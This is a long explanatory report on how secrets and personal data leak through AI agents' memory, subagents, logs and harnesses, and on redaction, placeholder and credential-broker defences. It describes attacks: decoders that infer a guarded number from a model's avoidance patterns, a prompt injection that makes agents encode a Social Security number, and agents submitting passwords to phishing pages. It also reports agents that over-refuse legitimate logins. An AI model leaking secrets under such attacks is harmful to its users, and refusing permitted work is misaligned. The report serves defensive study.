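Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, tested what summaries preserve. They planted random codes such as "XQ7-VIOLET-3829" in long chats, had an agent store the chats in memory, and later tried to get the codes back. Google's Gemma 3 12B revealed 73% of the codes when the memory held the user's original words and 29% when it held a summary of key facts. GPT-4o-mini revealed 70% and 28%. Recall of ordinary facts that can be paraphrased barely changed.

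Summarising thus removes many random strings but preserves most meaningful details. This is the opposite of what privacy requires, because the details that survive are often the ones that cannot be revoked. Summarising is not a safe way to remove keys either, since it kept more than a quarter of the codes. The experiment used chat memory, but a coding agent's summary is meant to preserve whatever the agent needs next, which could well include a password it is using.

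Summaries also complicate deletion. In a smaller test with 50 chats, Chen and colleagues deleted a code from the original record only, and the agent could still recover it from the summary in about 20% of cases. This fell to zero when they rewrote the summary from the cleaned record, deleted the affected part or masked the code. *Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?* (2026) found that a shortened context can retain a preference the user had asked the system to forget.

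### A subagent as a barrier

Delegation might also reduce exposure if the subagent reads the sensitive source and returns only the answer. *The Harness Effect* (2026) describes a "context-firewall contract" in which the main agent receives only a short summary from the subagent. This is meant to save tokens, but it also limits how often a secret is resent.

Suppose the developer's agent had delegated the search for the misspelt server name to a subagent, which made four requests and read the configuration file after the first. The other three requests would each send the password to the provider. If the subagent reported only the misspelling, the total would stay at three instead of 35. If it quoted the whole file in its report and the main agent still made 35 more requests, the total would rise to 38.

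In ordinary harnesses, the outcome depends on the subagent's judgement. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) reproduces typical standing instructions that tell the subagent to "return only the requested output". A subagent could follow these instructions and still quote the password if it considers the whole file relevant. *Context Cartography* (2026) found no setting in the architecture it examined that lets a user control how much the subagent filters.

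Stricter designs fix the form of the answer before the subagent reads anything. In *L3M* (2026), an agent that sorts bug reports never opens them. A subagent reads each report and returns one of three words, which can convey at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) limits the answer to a yes or no, a number, a date or an option from a fixed list. Software checks the answer's type and withholds the subagent's reasoning from the main agent. Both designs are meant to stop planted instructions, but restricting the answer also limits how much secret information it can leak.

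Such a barrier keeps a secret out of the main agent's context only if software enforces the form of the answer, because an instruction to the model is not enough. The form must also be narrow, since an unrestricted whole number could encode an entire password. The system should limit repeated questions about the same source, because 81 answers, each chosen from just three possible words, could convey a password of 32 random hexadecimal characters. The task message must also not contain the secret.

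The main agent must also be unable to open the source itself, which usually takes extra work. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) tested whether subagents in command-line coding tools could write outside the project folder. In all 45 runs, they could do so exactly when the main agent could, so starting a subagent did not separate their permissions. If a one-word answer is unhelpful, the main agent may read the file itself.

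Even a perfect barrier between subagents and the main agent protects only the main agent's context. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* defines a subagent as "an isolated Claude instance", and each one sends its own requests to the provider. If a subagent reads a configuration file, the file's contents therefore still reach the provider, which logs and caches them like any other input.

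To keep the file from the provider, the user has to run the model that reads it on their own machine. *Ask Without Telling* (2026) proposes a small local model that keeps sensitive values on the device and asks a larger cloud model for advice. The design assumes that the cloud provider may store and analyse everything it receives. *PAAC* (2026) also pairs a local model, of about 4 billion parameters, with a cloud model, Gemini 3 Flash, and measures how many private details remain in the text that reaches the cloud. That measurement is necessary because the small model decides what to send, and the user cannot take back a detail it fails to remove.

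## Experiments on telling a model to keep a secret

The easiest way to protect a secret in an agent's context is to tell the model not to reveal it. Developers usually put this instruction in the system prompt, the text that opens every request. In an example from Anthropic's *Reduce prompt leak*, a model must use a proprietary formula to calculate a company's earnings without ever mentioning the formula. Anthropic warns that no such method is foolproof and that elaborate secrecy rules can make the model worse at its actual task. It advises developers to leave out any proprietary detail the model does not need.

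### Direct requests and harmless ones

In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues gave eight commercial models a secret number and told them not to reveal it, hint at it or encode it. The researchers then asked for the number outright, using five requests and four numbers. The models refused every time, and none of the 160 replies contained the secret. Earlier models did worse on a different test. They disclosed secrets 39% to 57% of the time despite privacy instructions, according to a study by Mireshghallah and colleagues cited in Holtzman and West's *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026).

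A persistent adversary is a harder test than five fixed requests. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) report that such an adversary obtained a protected code from 296 of 363 models instructed to guard it. OWASP, a software security organisation, advises developers in its guide *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control, and to keep credentials out of it.

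Fairoze and colleagues were mainly interested in models that do refuse. They tested whether a secret still affects a model's answers to harmless requests, using a game:

1. The researchers put a random number in the system prompt, with the order to keep it private.
2. The attacker, who cannot see the system prompt, sends ordinary requests, such as one for a list of random numbers.
3. The attacker guesses the secret from the replies.

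The attacker prepares by practising on the same public model. They give it secrets of their own, collect its replies, and use these to train a decoder, a small language model that estimates how well each possible secret fits a reply. In the game, the attacker chooses the secret b that best explains all the replies together:

guess = the b that maximises ∏ P(r | p, b),

where P(r | p, b) is the probability that the model gives reply r to request p if the secret is b. For longer numbers, the researchers also built a version that works from left to right and sends a fresh request for each digit.

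The attack recovered every two-digit secret in the test from two of the models. It recovered the whole of a four-digit secret in up to 82% of cases, where a blind guess would succeed once in 10,000 tries. With eight-digit secrets, it got up to 41% of the digits right, against 10% by chance. When the researchers shuffled the secrets in the training data, the decoders did almost no better than chance, so the signal comes from the secret.

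Replies to requests for lists of numbers leaked the most, and open-ended writing leaked almost nothing about two-digit secrets. In a further test with 178 real chat requests and a one-digit secret, the researchers removed every digit from the replies, and a decoder still identified Claude Opus 4.6's secret 61% of the time from the remaining wording and content.

### How avoidance gives a number away

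Fairoze and colleagues attribute the leakage to suppression. A model told to protect a number tends to avoid writing it, even in a list of random numbers, where writing it would reveal nothing. Suppose a model picked two-digit numbers evenly but never wrote the protected one. In 1,000 picks, every other number would appear about ten times, so a number that never appeared would almost certainly be the secret. Even without a secret, real models pick some numbers more often than others, so the attacker needs a decoder trained on that model's output.

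The researchers define

suppression = 1 − P(secret) / P(uniform),

where P(secret) is how often the model writes the protected number and P(uniform) is how often an even draw would produce it. For two digits, P(uniform) is 1%. Opus 4.6 had a suppression of 0.63, so it wrote the protected number about 0.37% of the time.

Across the eight models, suppression and leakage had a rank correlation of 0.95, but this comes mostly from the gap between models that leak and models that don't. Among three leaky models, the correlation was only 0.50, which means little with so few models.

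GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast resisted the attack. A two-digit secret has 100 possible values, or log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits of uncertainty. After the decoder read these two models' replies, its uncertainty was still 6.62 and 6.52 bits, respectively. For Opus 4.6, it fell to 4.18 bits, equivalent to about 18 equally likely candidates. The resistant models showed little tendency to avoid the secret number, so their lists looked much the same whatever it was. GPT-5.4 nano did leak slightly on one-digit secrets in the test with real chat requests, though.

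A test that put several two-digit numbers in the context and marked only one as secret gives better evidence for suppression. In the simplest version, the decoder recovered the secret number from Opus 4.6 in 38% of cases and from Gemini 3.1 Pro in 54%. It recovered the other numbers no more often than chance.

If avoidance causes the leak, a sterner instruction could make it worse. The researchers trained decoders on replies produced under their standard instruction, then tested them on replies produced under other wordings. The table shows the share of digits recovered from two-digit secrets; random guessing would recover 10%.

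| Instruction | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, formal confidentiality policy | 64% | 62% | 68% |
| Standard secrecy instruction | 43% | 42% | 70% |
| One line asking for privacy | 5% | 17% | 69% |
| Entry in a memory file marked confidential | 4% | 8% | 66% |

For Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the most forceful wording made the secret easiest to recover. Each figure is based on only ten secrets, and a decoder trained on the one-line version might recover more from that version. But Opus 4.6 also showed almost no suppression under the casual wordings, which fits the explanation.

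Holtzman and West found a similar effect in fiction. They gave models a secret word, told them not to reveal it, and asked for a short story. No story contained the word. The same model then read a pair of stories and had to pick the one written with a given secret. Opus 4.6 picked correctly 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When Opus 4.6 was told to avoid every association with the word, its stories strayed so far from the subject that it picked correctly only 25% of the time, so an attacker who reversed its choices would be right 75% of the time.

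With the stronger instruction, readers who had up to 20 guesses named the exact word in 2 of 210 trials, down from 45. Short jokes leaked nothing, because the models told much the same stock jokes whatever the secret was.

### What an attacker needs

The number attack works only if the attacker knows the secret's length and can send requests to the agent that holds it. It also helps to know which model the agent uses. The context must mark the value as secret, though that isn't always enough. When the researchers put a two-digit secret in a confidential memory file among many other numbers, recovery fell to 3% for Opus 4.6 and to chance for GPT-5.4, but stayed at 60% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

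This attack poses little threat to the database password in the 40-request session, because the password is much longer than eight digits and nobody marked it as secret. Telling the model to guard the password would mark it as secret, which would remove one of the attacker's obstacles.

Money is a smaller obstacle. Collecting enough replies to attack two-digit secrets cost about $3 to $209 for the leaky models, and the eight-digit attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro cost about $33,000. An attacker pays this once per model and can then use the decoder against any of that model's users.

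Yes-or-no facts about a person may be more exposed than passwords. In another experiment, Opus 4.6 wrote routine texts for a user whose stored memories included having read two books on adoption. An email about the user's productivity at work did not mention the books, but a trained classifier inferred from it that this memory was in the context. The experiment covered a single user profile and the classifier was far from certain, but a leaked fact about someone's family can't be changed the way a password can.

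The last experiment used prompt injection against a personal assistant whose memory file contained a nine-digit US Social Security number, which people can rarely change. Neither Opus 4.6 nor Gemini 3.1 Pro disclosed the number in about 350 direct requests each. An automatically optimised injection then made the agents encode the digits in their replies. It extracted all nine digits this way in 52 of 70 trials with Opus 4.6 and 29 of 70 with Gemini. Gemini never wrote the number openly, but Opus 4.6 also did so in 69 of its trials, where a simple output filter could catch it.

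### Leaking and refusing in CredLeakBench

An agent can also disclose a password by typing it into the wrong website. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven models that operated a browser and had access to a user's passwords and personal details. Some login pages were legitimate, and others were phishing pages, which imitate a trusted service to collect passwords. All the services were fictional. The researchers recorded what each agent submitted and did not rely on its own report of what it did.

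In the directed setting, the user gives the agent a link and asks it to log in. In the autonomous setting, the agent manages an inbox without being explicitly asked to log in. The leak rate is the share of phishing cases in which the agent submits private data, and the false-refusal rate is the share of legitimate cases in which it fails to act.

Claude Opus 4.8 leaked in 31.2% of directed cases but only 1.8% of autonomous ones, while its false refusals rose from 6.6% to 88.3%. These figures compare two kinds of task, so they do not measure the effect of an instruction. They do show how a low leak rate can mislead. The benchmark combines the two rates as

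balanced accuracy = ½ [(1 − leak rate) + (1 − false-refusal rate)].

By this measure, Opus 4.8 fell from 81.1% to 54.9%, and an agent that refused everything would score 50%. Opus 4.8 leaked less mainly because it almost never logged in.

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), a study for the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea, also avoids counting inaction as safety. It tested three agents on 12 routine tasks with no attacker. If an agent never sent the email in which it might have leaked something, the researchers left that check out of its safety score and counted the omission separately. None of the agents was both fully correct and fully safe across all the tasks.

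Ahmed and colleagues also varied the instructions. The table lists the leak rate, then the false-refusal rate, for five of the seven models in the directed setting.

| Model | No guidance | General safety advice | Domain check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.9%, 18.8% | 53.6%, 7.8% | 12.0%, 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31.2%, 25.5% | 23.4%, 24.0% | 12.5%, 1.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 71.9%, 25.0% | 70.3%, 21.9% | 22.4%, 1.6% |
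| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 64.1%, 0.0% | 59.4%, 0.0% | 25.0%, 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9%, 5.2% | 88.5%, 6.8% | 71.9%, 15.6% |

The general advice to act safely and use good judgement made little difference to most models. The domain check, an instruction to compare the page's address with the organisation's official one, reduced both leaks and refusals for most models. Part of the gain must come from the official address itself, which the researchers supplied only with the check.

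The check also doesn't detect unencrypted connections. In one in eight phishing cases, the address was correct but the connection was unencrypted, so anyone on the network path could read the password. Agents compared the names, found a match and logged in. This probably explains nearly all the leaks that remained for the two Claude models. After logging in, agents often filled in a follow-up page with fields for identity and financial details, which are harder to replace than a password.

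Asking the models to be cautious mostly made them refuse. When the user asked GPT-5-mini to vet the link first, its leak rate in the directed setting fell from 59.9% to 9.4%, but its false refusals rose from zero to 46.9%. In the autonomous setting, a rule restricting personal data to official websites cut Gemini 3.6 Flash's leaks from 16.7% to 6.2% and raised its false refusals from 31.2% to 87.5%.

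*1Password's new benchmark teaches AI agents how not to get scammed* (Meller, 2026) provides the best evidence that instructions help. 1Password, which sells a password manager, ran eight models through 30 workplace scenarios, three times with a 1,200-word security guide and three times without. The guide reduced critical failures, such as sending a password to a stranger, from 287 to 10. In one scenario, the user asked the agent to forward meeting notes that contained database passwords. Every model forwarded them every time without the guide, but six of the eight consistently refused when they had it.

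1Password wrote both the scenarios and the guide. Meller gives no false-refusal rate, so some of the improvement could be excess caution. But the guide gave concrete procedures, such as reading a document before sharing it and checking a web address before opening it. Together with the domain check, this suggests that developers should tell the model what to verify and give it the facts it needs to do so.

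### Why stored copies remain

An instruction to keep a secret can prevent some new copies of it. An agent that declines to forward the meeting notes keeps the passwords out of another mailbox, and one that leaves a password out of a command keeps it out of Claude Code's approval file. But the model can guard a secret only after receiving it. Fairoze and colleagues sent a secret number to a provider with each of their 160 direct requests, so the provider received it even when the model refused.

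Likewise, in the 40-request session, an instruction never to reveal a password would not have prevented any of the 35 transmissions. The programs that store copies of them do not wait for the model's decision.

Telling a model to keep a secret might even help an intruder who has stolen stored traces and can search thousands of them for phrases such as "never reveal". To keep a secret from the provider, software has to mask it before the harness sends the request, or keep it out of the context.

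## The Hermes export and the limits of redaction and placeholders

Masking software protects only the copies made after it runs. Users of Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research, learned in October 2026 from a notice on the project's public issue tracker that exported agent profiles could contain working credentials. A profile holds an agent's settings, skills and memories, and users export one to move it to another computer or give it to someone else.

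The fullest description comes from Foma (2026), an AI agent that has its own Hermes installation and publishes notes. The exporter left out the obvious files, such as those for passwords, login tokens and logs, but it included error dumps. When a request to the model provider failed, Hermes saved the whole request for debugging, including the Authorization header, which holds the credential for the account the harness is using. Foma found seven dumps in its own installation, each with a live bearer credential in plain text.

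In August, Nous Research's *Profile Commands Reference* stated that exports always exclude `auth.json` and `.env`, the two main credential files. Excluding these files does not protect a key that Hermes has copied from one of them into a file that is not excluded.

*Security Issue*, an entry on the same tracker, had reported the dumps months earlier, describing a version that masked all but the first eight and last four characters of each key. It rated the risk low to medium because only the owner's computer account could open the folder, but warned that a readable backup would expose the dumps. A proposed code change, officialasishkumar's *fix*, would have removed the header altogether, but it was still open in May.

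The twelve visible characters probably mattered little. In the author's example, the first eight are a prefix shared by many tokens of that type, and the last four reveal at most 24 bits of a much longer string. The rest of the dump was worse for privacy because it contained the complete message history, including whatever the agent had read.

Nous Research has since made two fixes. Version 0.22 cleans the export, and since 12 November the development version has masked the header and redacted the rest of the request before writing a dump. Neither fix changes the dumps already on users' disks. Foma tested this in October by planting an invented key in a dump and running a forensic script that reads dumps directly from the disk. The script output the key unchanged. The notice advised affected users to rotate their keys.

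### Filtering before reading, at writing and at export

Hermes filters data at several points, which Nous Research's *Security* and Nous Research's *Profile Distributions* describe.

| Moment | What Hermes filters | What can get past |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model reads | File tools refuse to open `.env` files; Hermes masks known key formats in some tools' error messages | A shell command can still print the file |
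| When the harness writes a record | Hermes masks secrets in log files and, since November, in error dumps | The session database keeps commands exactly as the agent ran them |
| When the user exports a profile | Hermes leaves out credential files by name | Secrets or personal details written into skills, memories or sessions |

Filtering before the model reads gives the widest protection, because the provider, the transcript and any subagent receive only the masked text. Filtering a record protects that record and copies of it, while filtering an export protects only the exported copy and leaves the user's original unfiltered. Nous Research warns that in exports, "credentials are filtered by filename; content is not."

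However, a filter on the model's input would not have prevented the Hermes leak. The harness adds the Authorization header to the request separately from the context, so the model never saw the key. The leaked key was the harness's own credential, whereas Foma blames the leak on agents having to see their users' credentials. Developers therefore need to filter what the harness records as well as what the model reads.

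In April, Nous Research's *Hermes Agent Security Policy* (2026) explained that redaction applied only to displayed output and left the underlying values intact. A user who saw a masked key in the chat could easily have assumed that Hermes had masked it on disk too.

It also matters whose computer runs the filter. Hermes users can publish an agent as a git repository, and Hermes strips out secret files on the recipient's computer during installation. This keeps the author's secrets out of the recipient's profile, but by then the author has already published them. Nous Research tells authors to set up an ignore list before their first commit.

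### How detectors recognise secrets and personal data

The simplest detectors look for known formats. GitHub access tokens can start with `ghp_` and OpenAI keys with `sk-`, so a short search pattern finds them. Hermes also masks text that follows labels such as `password=` in tool errors. This method finds only the formats and labels its developers anticipated. Until a patch in June 2026, Hermes missed Google login tokens that appeared without a label, according to DrMBL's *Hermes Agent Post-Velocity Security Sprint*.

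A second method measures how random a string looks, which can reveal a key in an unfamiliar format. The usual measure is Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c),

where p(c) is the share of the string's characters that are the character c. The password "sunflower" has nine different letters and an entropy of log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits per character. The ordinary word "configuration" scores slightly higher, at 3.24. A detector that flagged the password would have to flag the word too.

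Short strings cannot score highly however random they are, because a string of n characters has at most log₂ n bits of entropy per character. Yelp's scanner detect-secrets has used a default threshold of 4.5 bits for one common type of key, which no string shorter than 23 characters can reach. Many harmless strings, such as git commit identifiers, are also as random as keys. Lowering the threshold therefore catches more secrets but produces more false alarms.

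Classifiers trained on many labelled examples can also use the surrounding words, for instance to recognise "sunflower" as a password in "log in with sunflower". Personal data usually requires this approach, since names have no fixed format and "Rose" may be a person or a flower. Identity numbers are easier to detect, and some contain a built-in check. The last digit of a payment card number depends on the others, so a detector can reject nine out of ten random numbers of the right length.

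### Measured accuracy

A detector's recall is the share of real secrets it finds, and its precision is the share of its alarms that are real secrets. Basak, Cox, Reaves and colleagues (2023) compared credential scanners in *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools*. Gitleaks had the highest recall, at 88%, but its precision was 46%. GitHub's scanner had the highest precision, at 75%.

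Results depend heavily on the material scanned. Gitleaks flagged only about half of the Claude Code approval files in which Apiiro had found secrets. Its true recall may be lower, because the total leaves out any file whose secrets Apiiro's own method missed.

Reported results for trained models are much better. In *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025), Rahman, Ahmed, Wahab and colleagues reported an F1 score of 0.985 for a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), so a high score requires both to be high. But the model judged only strings that search patterns had already selected, so it could not detect a password the patterns missed.

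OpenAI reported 98% recall and 94% precision on personal data for Privacy Filter, a small model it released in 2026 that developers can run locally. The benchmark consists of synthetic text, which tends to be tidier than the emails, logs and unfinished notes that agents read, so recall may be lower in real use, particularly for unusual names and document types.

### Three missed secrets in 300

Even 99% recall is inadequate for large amounts of data. If a detector with recall r processes n secrets, it misses n(1 − r) of them on average. If the misses are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − rⁿ. For 300 secrets, the results are:

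| Recall | Average number missed | Chance of missing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 36 | Over 99.9% |
| 98% | 6 | 99.8% |
| 99% | 3 | 95% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 26% |
| 99.99% | 0.03 | 3% |

To have a 95% chance of catching all 300, a detector would need a recall of about 99.983%.

Real misses are correlated. A detector that lacks a pattern for one service's key format will probably miss every key from that service. This clustering leaves the average at three but changes the distribution, so that many users have nothing exposed and a few have a whole set of keys exposed. A detector that misses the database password in request 6 of the 40-request session will probably also miss it in the remaining 34.

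Aggressive filtering also removes text that contains no secrets. Going by gitleaks' 2023 figures, a scan of material with 300 secrets would find 264 of them and raise about 310 false alarms. A security team can dismiss a false alarm, but an automatic filter deletes the text, and the agent may need it, as some worker agents did in the AgentLeak test.

### Swapping a value for a placeholder

A placeholder can preserve more of the text's usefulness than deletion, because the model can still refer to the missing value. Hall, in *Your Coding Agent Doesn't Need Your Secrets*, describes a local program that sits between a coding agent and the provider:

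1. The program scans each outgoing request and replaces every sensitive value with a labelled stand-in, such as `REDACTED_PHONE:8f3a`. Each distinct value gets its own stand-in.
2. It adds an instruction that tells the model to treat the stand-ins as opaque and copy them exactly.
3. The model writes its answer or tool call with the stand-ins.
4. The program looks up each stand-in in a table, which it keeps encrypted in memory, and restores the original value.

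Hall considers the added instruction essential because a model may otherwise treat the placeholder as junk or a blank to fill in. He says existing tools do not provide the whole procedure. Presidio, Microsoft's tool for finding personal data, can replace a value reversibly, but it produces an encrypted string that needs a separate decryption step, and detect-secrets only detects secrets. Hall reports that his program works in his tests but gives no error rates.

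In the 40-request session, this method would send the provider a placeholder 35 times and never the password, as long as the detector recognised it. If the agent then wrote a command to test the database, the harness would restore the password just before running the command.

If Claude Code's harness restored the password before saving the approval rule, the rule would contain the real password again, and the local transcript could too. To prevent this, the harness would have to save both with the placeholder and restore the password only in the copy of the command that it runs.

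### How a browser agent fills in a login form

Browser Use, an open-source agent that operates websites, offered a version of this method in 2025. The developer supplies a list of names and real values, for example `x_user` and `x_password`, and can restrict each value to a particular website. The agent then logs in as follows:

1. The model receives the names but not the values.
2. It reads the login page and asks the harness to type `x_password` into the password box.
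3. The harness replaces the name with the real password and types it.
4. Before the next request, the harness searches the page's text for the real values and replaces them with their names.

This needs no detector because the developer has already listed the secrets. The harness searches for those exact strings, so it can find even "sunflower". It misses secrets the developer left off the list, such as a recovery code that the site displays after login.

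Screenshots can also expose sensitive values to the model. The Browser Use developers warned of this and advised turning images off. A website normally displays a password as dots, but it shows names, addresses and card numbers in full.

H Company, which also makes browser agents, offers a vault that inserts individual secrets when the agent fills in a login form. As an alternative, it offers saved browser profiles, which restore cookies and other session data so that the agent starts already logged in. With a saved profile, the password never has to enter the page, but the cookies may work for anyone who copies them. With either method, the agent can read whatever the account contains once it is logged in, so protecting a hospital password doesn't stop the agent from reading the medical records in that account.

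### When a placeholder fails

Placeholders work only if the model does not need the real value. In the 40-request session, the developer might want to hide the database server's name because it identifies a client, but the bug is a misspelling in that name. If the harness replaces the correct and misspelt names with two different placeholders, the model can detect that the names differ but not that one is a typing error. Placeholders would also hide the cause of the problem if a password broke a length rule or an address had the wrong postal district.

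The harness can sometimes answer such questions without revealing the value, for example by reporting the password's length or whether two names differ by a single letter. But each answer releases some information, and somebody has to build the check before the agent needs it.

Models may also alter the stand-in. A common login method for web services encodes the username and password together as a new string. If the model performs this encoding on the stand-in, the harness can no longer find it and the login fails. Hall says that models rarely have to modify a secret, and that values split between two pieces of a streamed answer are an annoying problem. A harness can handle split values by waiting for the rest of the stand-in before it passes the text on.

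Most of these failures break the task without exposing the secret. OpenClaw's *Secrets*, which documents another open-source agent, describes a further safeguard on supported connections, where the software refuses to send anything that looks like a placeholder but is not in its records.

An echo, by contrast, does expose the secret. A website may show a submitted account number on a confirmation page, or a failed command may print the password it received. OpenClaw warns that a permitted service can return the real credential to the agent this way. The harness can search each result for known values, but a simple search misses a value that the service has encoded, split across two lines or drawn in an image. The missed value then enters the context, and later requests resend it.

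A harness can also restore a value in the wrong place. In CredLeakBench, agents typed passwords into phishing pages. Placeholders would not have prevented this if the harness had replaced them with the real passwords on any page the model chose. The harness has to check the destination itself, as Browser Use can when the developer ties a value to a website. Some systems replace the placeholder at the network boundary, so the real value never enters the agent's machine.

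### Recognising people from the remaining text

Removing the obvious identifiers from personal data often isn't enough to hide who it describes. Suppose an agent's notes describe a patient whose job is held by one person in 10,000 and who lives in a town of 50,000. If the job is as common there as elsewhere, about five people fit the description. The month of the patient's birthday would probably narrow that to one. None of these details is a name or a number that a typical filter removes.

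*A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether someone who knew a few harmless facts about a person could use those facts to match the person to a redacted text and learn more. By the paper's measure, a commercial Microsoft tool for removing personal identifiers failed to protect 74% of the information in a collection of medical cases. Differential privacy reduced the leakage but made the text considerably less useful.

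Agents have made this kind of matching easier. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, without the participants' names. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) used ordinary language models with web search on 24 of the interviews with scientists. The models linked six of the interviews to specific scientific publications and in some cases identified the interviewee. Scientists are easier to find than most people because they publish descriptions of their work, so the rate for other professions may be lower.

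Consistent placeholders can make the matching easier. If `PERSON_1` always stands for the same client, the model can follow a long case, but so can anyone who obtains the trace. Using a new placeholder in each session limits how much text a reader can connect, but it also prevents the agent from recognising a returning client.

Rewriting the whole request removes more context than replacing names does. *PAPILLON* (2024), by Siyan Li, Raghuram, Khattab and colleagues, has a small local model write a safer request for a larger commercial one and then combine the reply with the private details. The best version kept answer quality high for 85.5% of requests and reduced leakage to 7.5% of the private information, but the details that leaked cannot be taken back.

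### Which data each method can protect

Placeholders work well for values that the user can list in advance and the model only has to pass along, such as a database password, a bank account number or a passport number. Exact matching avoids the recall problem for the listed values. The harness must still restore each value only at the right destination, keep it out of its own records and check whether the results repeat it.

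Pattern-based redaction is a useful second layer for keys that nobody listed, especially in logs and error dumps. It will miss some, but the owner can rotate an exposed key once somebody notices. The same miss rate is much harder to accept for identity numbers or medical details, which remain sensitive after a leak. At a clinic that processes 300 patient records a day, a detector with 98% recall would miss about six identifiers a day, even if each record contained only one.

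Replacing names can be enough for routine text, such as a request to move a delivery, in which the other details fit many people. It is not enough for a distinctive medical history or a dispute between named companies, because the events themselves may identify the people involved.

Neither redaction nor placeholders protect information that the model has to understand to do its work. An agent cannot assess a diagnosis or improve the wording of a contract if the harness has masked the text. For such tasks, the user has to run the model on their own machine, accept that the provider will receive the text, or not give the agent the task.

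## Credential brokers and the test of the Corvic vault

The model doesn't need to read a key, because the agent only needs the service to accept its requests. A credential broker is a separate service that holds the real credentials and adds them to requests after they leave the agent's machine. It does the same job as a harness that replaces placeholders with real credentials, but it runs where the agent's commands cannot reach.

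### One request through a broker

Suppose the developer in the 40-request session asks the agent to propose the repaired code to colleagues on GitHub. Infisical's *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained* follows a similar request through Agent Vault, an open-source broker that Infisical, a maker of software for storing secrets, released in April 2026:

1. The agent calls `api.github.com` and puts the placeholder `__github_token__` where GitHub expects an access token.
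2. The agent's machine sends its outgoing web traffic through the broker, so the request goes there first.
3. The broker identifies the agent, finds the rule for `api.github.com` and decrypts the real token in its own memory.
4. The broker replaces the placeholder with the real token.
5. The broker forwards the request to GitHub, which handles it as an ordinary authenticated call.
6. GitHub's answer returns through the broker to the agent.

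Encryption normally prevents anyone between the agent and GitHub from changing the request, so in Infisical's later version the agent's machine trusts certificates that the broker issues, according to Infisical's *Security & Architecture*. This lets the broker decrypt the request, add the token and open a second encrypted connection to GitHub. The broker can also read everything else the agent exchanges with GitHub.

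The token stays out of the context because the harness builds the context from what the model writes and what the tools return, and both contain only the placeholder. Every copy made from them also contains only the placeholder, including the transcript, the provider's logs and any saved approval rule. If a badly written script prints its whole request, it prints the placeholder. A broker that also supplied the key for the model provider could have made the Hermes error dumps harmless, because Hermes would have had only a placeholder to save.

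However, a broker protects only the keys it holds. The agent in the example would still read the database password in the project's configuration file. To prevent this, the developer would have to move the password to the broker and leave a placeholder in the file. Even that might not work, because many brokers handle only web requests. Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* does not broker credentials for connections to Postgres, the database system in the example.

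### Sixteen probes of the Corvic vault

Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested whether a commercial broker, Corvic Security Vault, keeps its keys from the agent's code. All five authors work for Corvic AI, the company that makes it. They describe credential exposure as a chain of five stages:

1. Introduction: somebody puts a reusable secret into a message, a source file or a tool's settings.
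2. Propagation: copies spread to the context, conversation history, logs, memory and generated code.
3. Trigger: a planted instruction, a malicious tool result or an ordinary model error leads the agent to disclose or misuse the secret.
4. Execution: a credential with broad permissions allows somebody to read, change or delete data.
5. Persistence: a long-lived bearer credential keeps working for whoever copied it.

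Kenney and colleagues argue that a vault can eliminate introduction and propagation, because most places that make copies never receive the key. An agent without the key can still carry out a permitted but destructive operation, so the vault doesn't eliminate execution.

On 27 September 2026, the researchers ran two experiments in Corvic's sandbox, the isolated environment where an agent's programs run. The code in each experiment had access to one connector, a stored record that pairs a service's address with its key. One connector was for FRED, an economic database, and the other was for GitHub. The researchers set the expected result of each probe in advance.

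As a positive control, the code requested the account's details from GitHub without supplying a key, and the request succeeded. As negative controls, it called echo services, which return whatever request they receive, and OpenAI's API, for which it had no connector. The echoed requests contained no key, and OpenAI rejected the call because it had no key. The test needed both kinds of control because a sandbox without a network connection would also leak nothing.

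Other probes searched the sandbox itself. None of its 20 environment variables resembled a key, and none of 12 common credential files existed. The addresses from which cloud machines can obtain credentials did not respond. All 16 probes gave the expected result.

The FRED connector leaked nothing, but it didn't work. Its settings placed the key in a request header, but FRED requires it in the web address, so FRED rejected the request. Kenney and colleagues recorded this separately as a functional failure. The failure also weakens the experiment as evidence of secrecy, because FRED might have returned the same error if the vault had attached no key at all. Only the GitHub experiment shows that the vault supplied a working key to one service and withheld it from others.

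The sample is also small. A vault that failed 17% of such probes would still pass all 16 about once in 20 tries, since 0.83¹⁶ ≈ 0.05. This calculation assumes independent, randomly chosen probes, but the researchers chose theirs deliberately. They did not test redirects, login token renewal or a permitted service under an attacker's control. They also did not verify how Corvic stores keys or separates its customers. Because the probes were fixed, the experiments did not measure whether planted text could manipulate an agent. Kenney and colleagues consider an established prompt-injection benchmark the most valuable next test.

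They also scored eight threats with and without the vault by multiplying likelihood by impact, each on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Prompt injection through material the agent reads | 25 | 12 |
| Key sent to the wrong service | 20 | 4 |
| Key found in the agent's environment | 20 | 4 |
| Connector with excessive permissions | 20 | 15 |
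| Reuse of a stolen long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Leak through telemetry or errors | 16 | 8 |
| Misconfigured connector | 9 | 6 |

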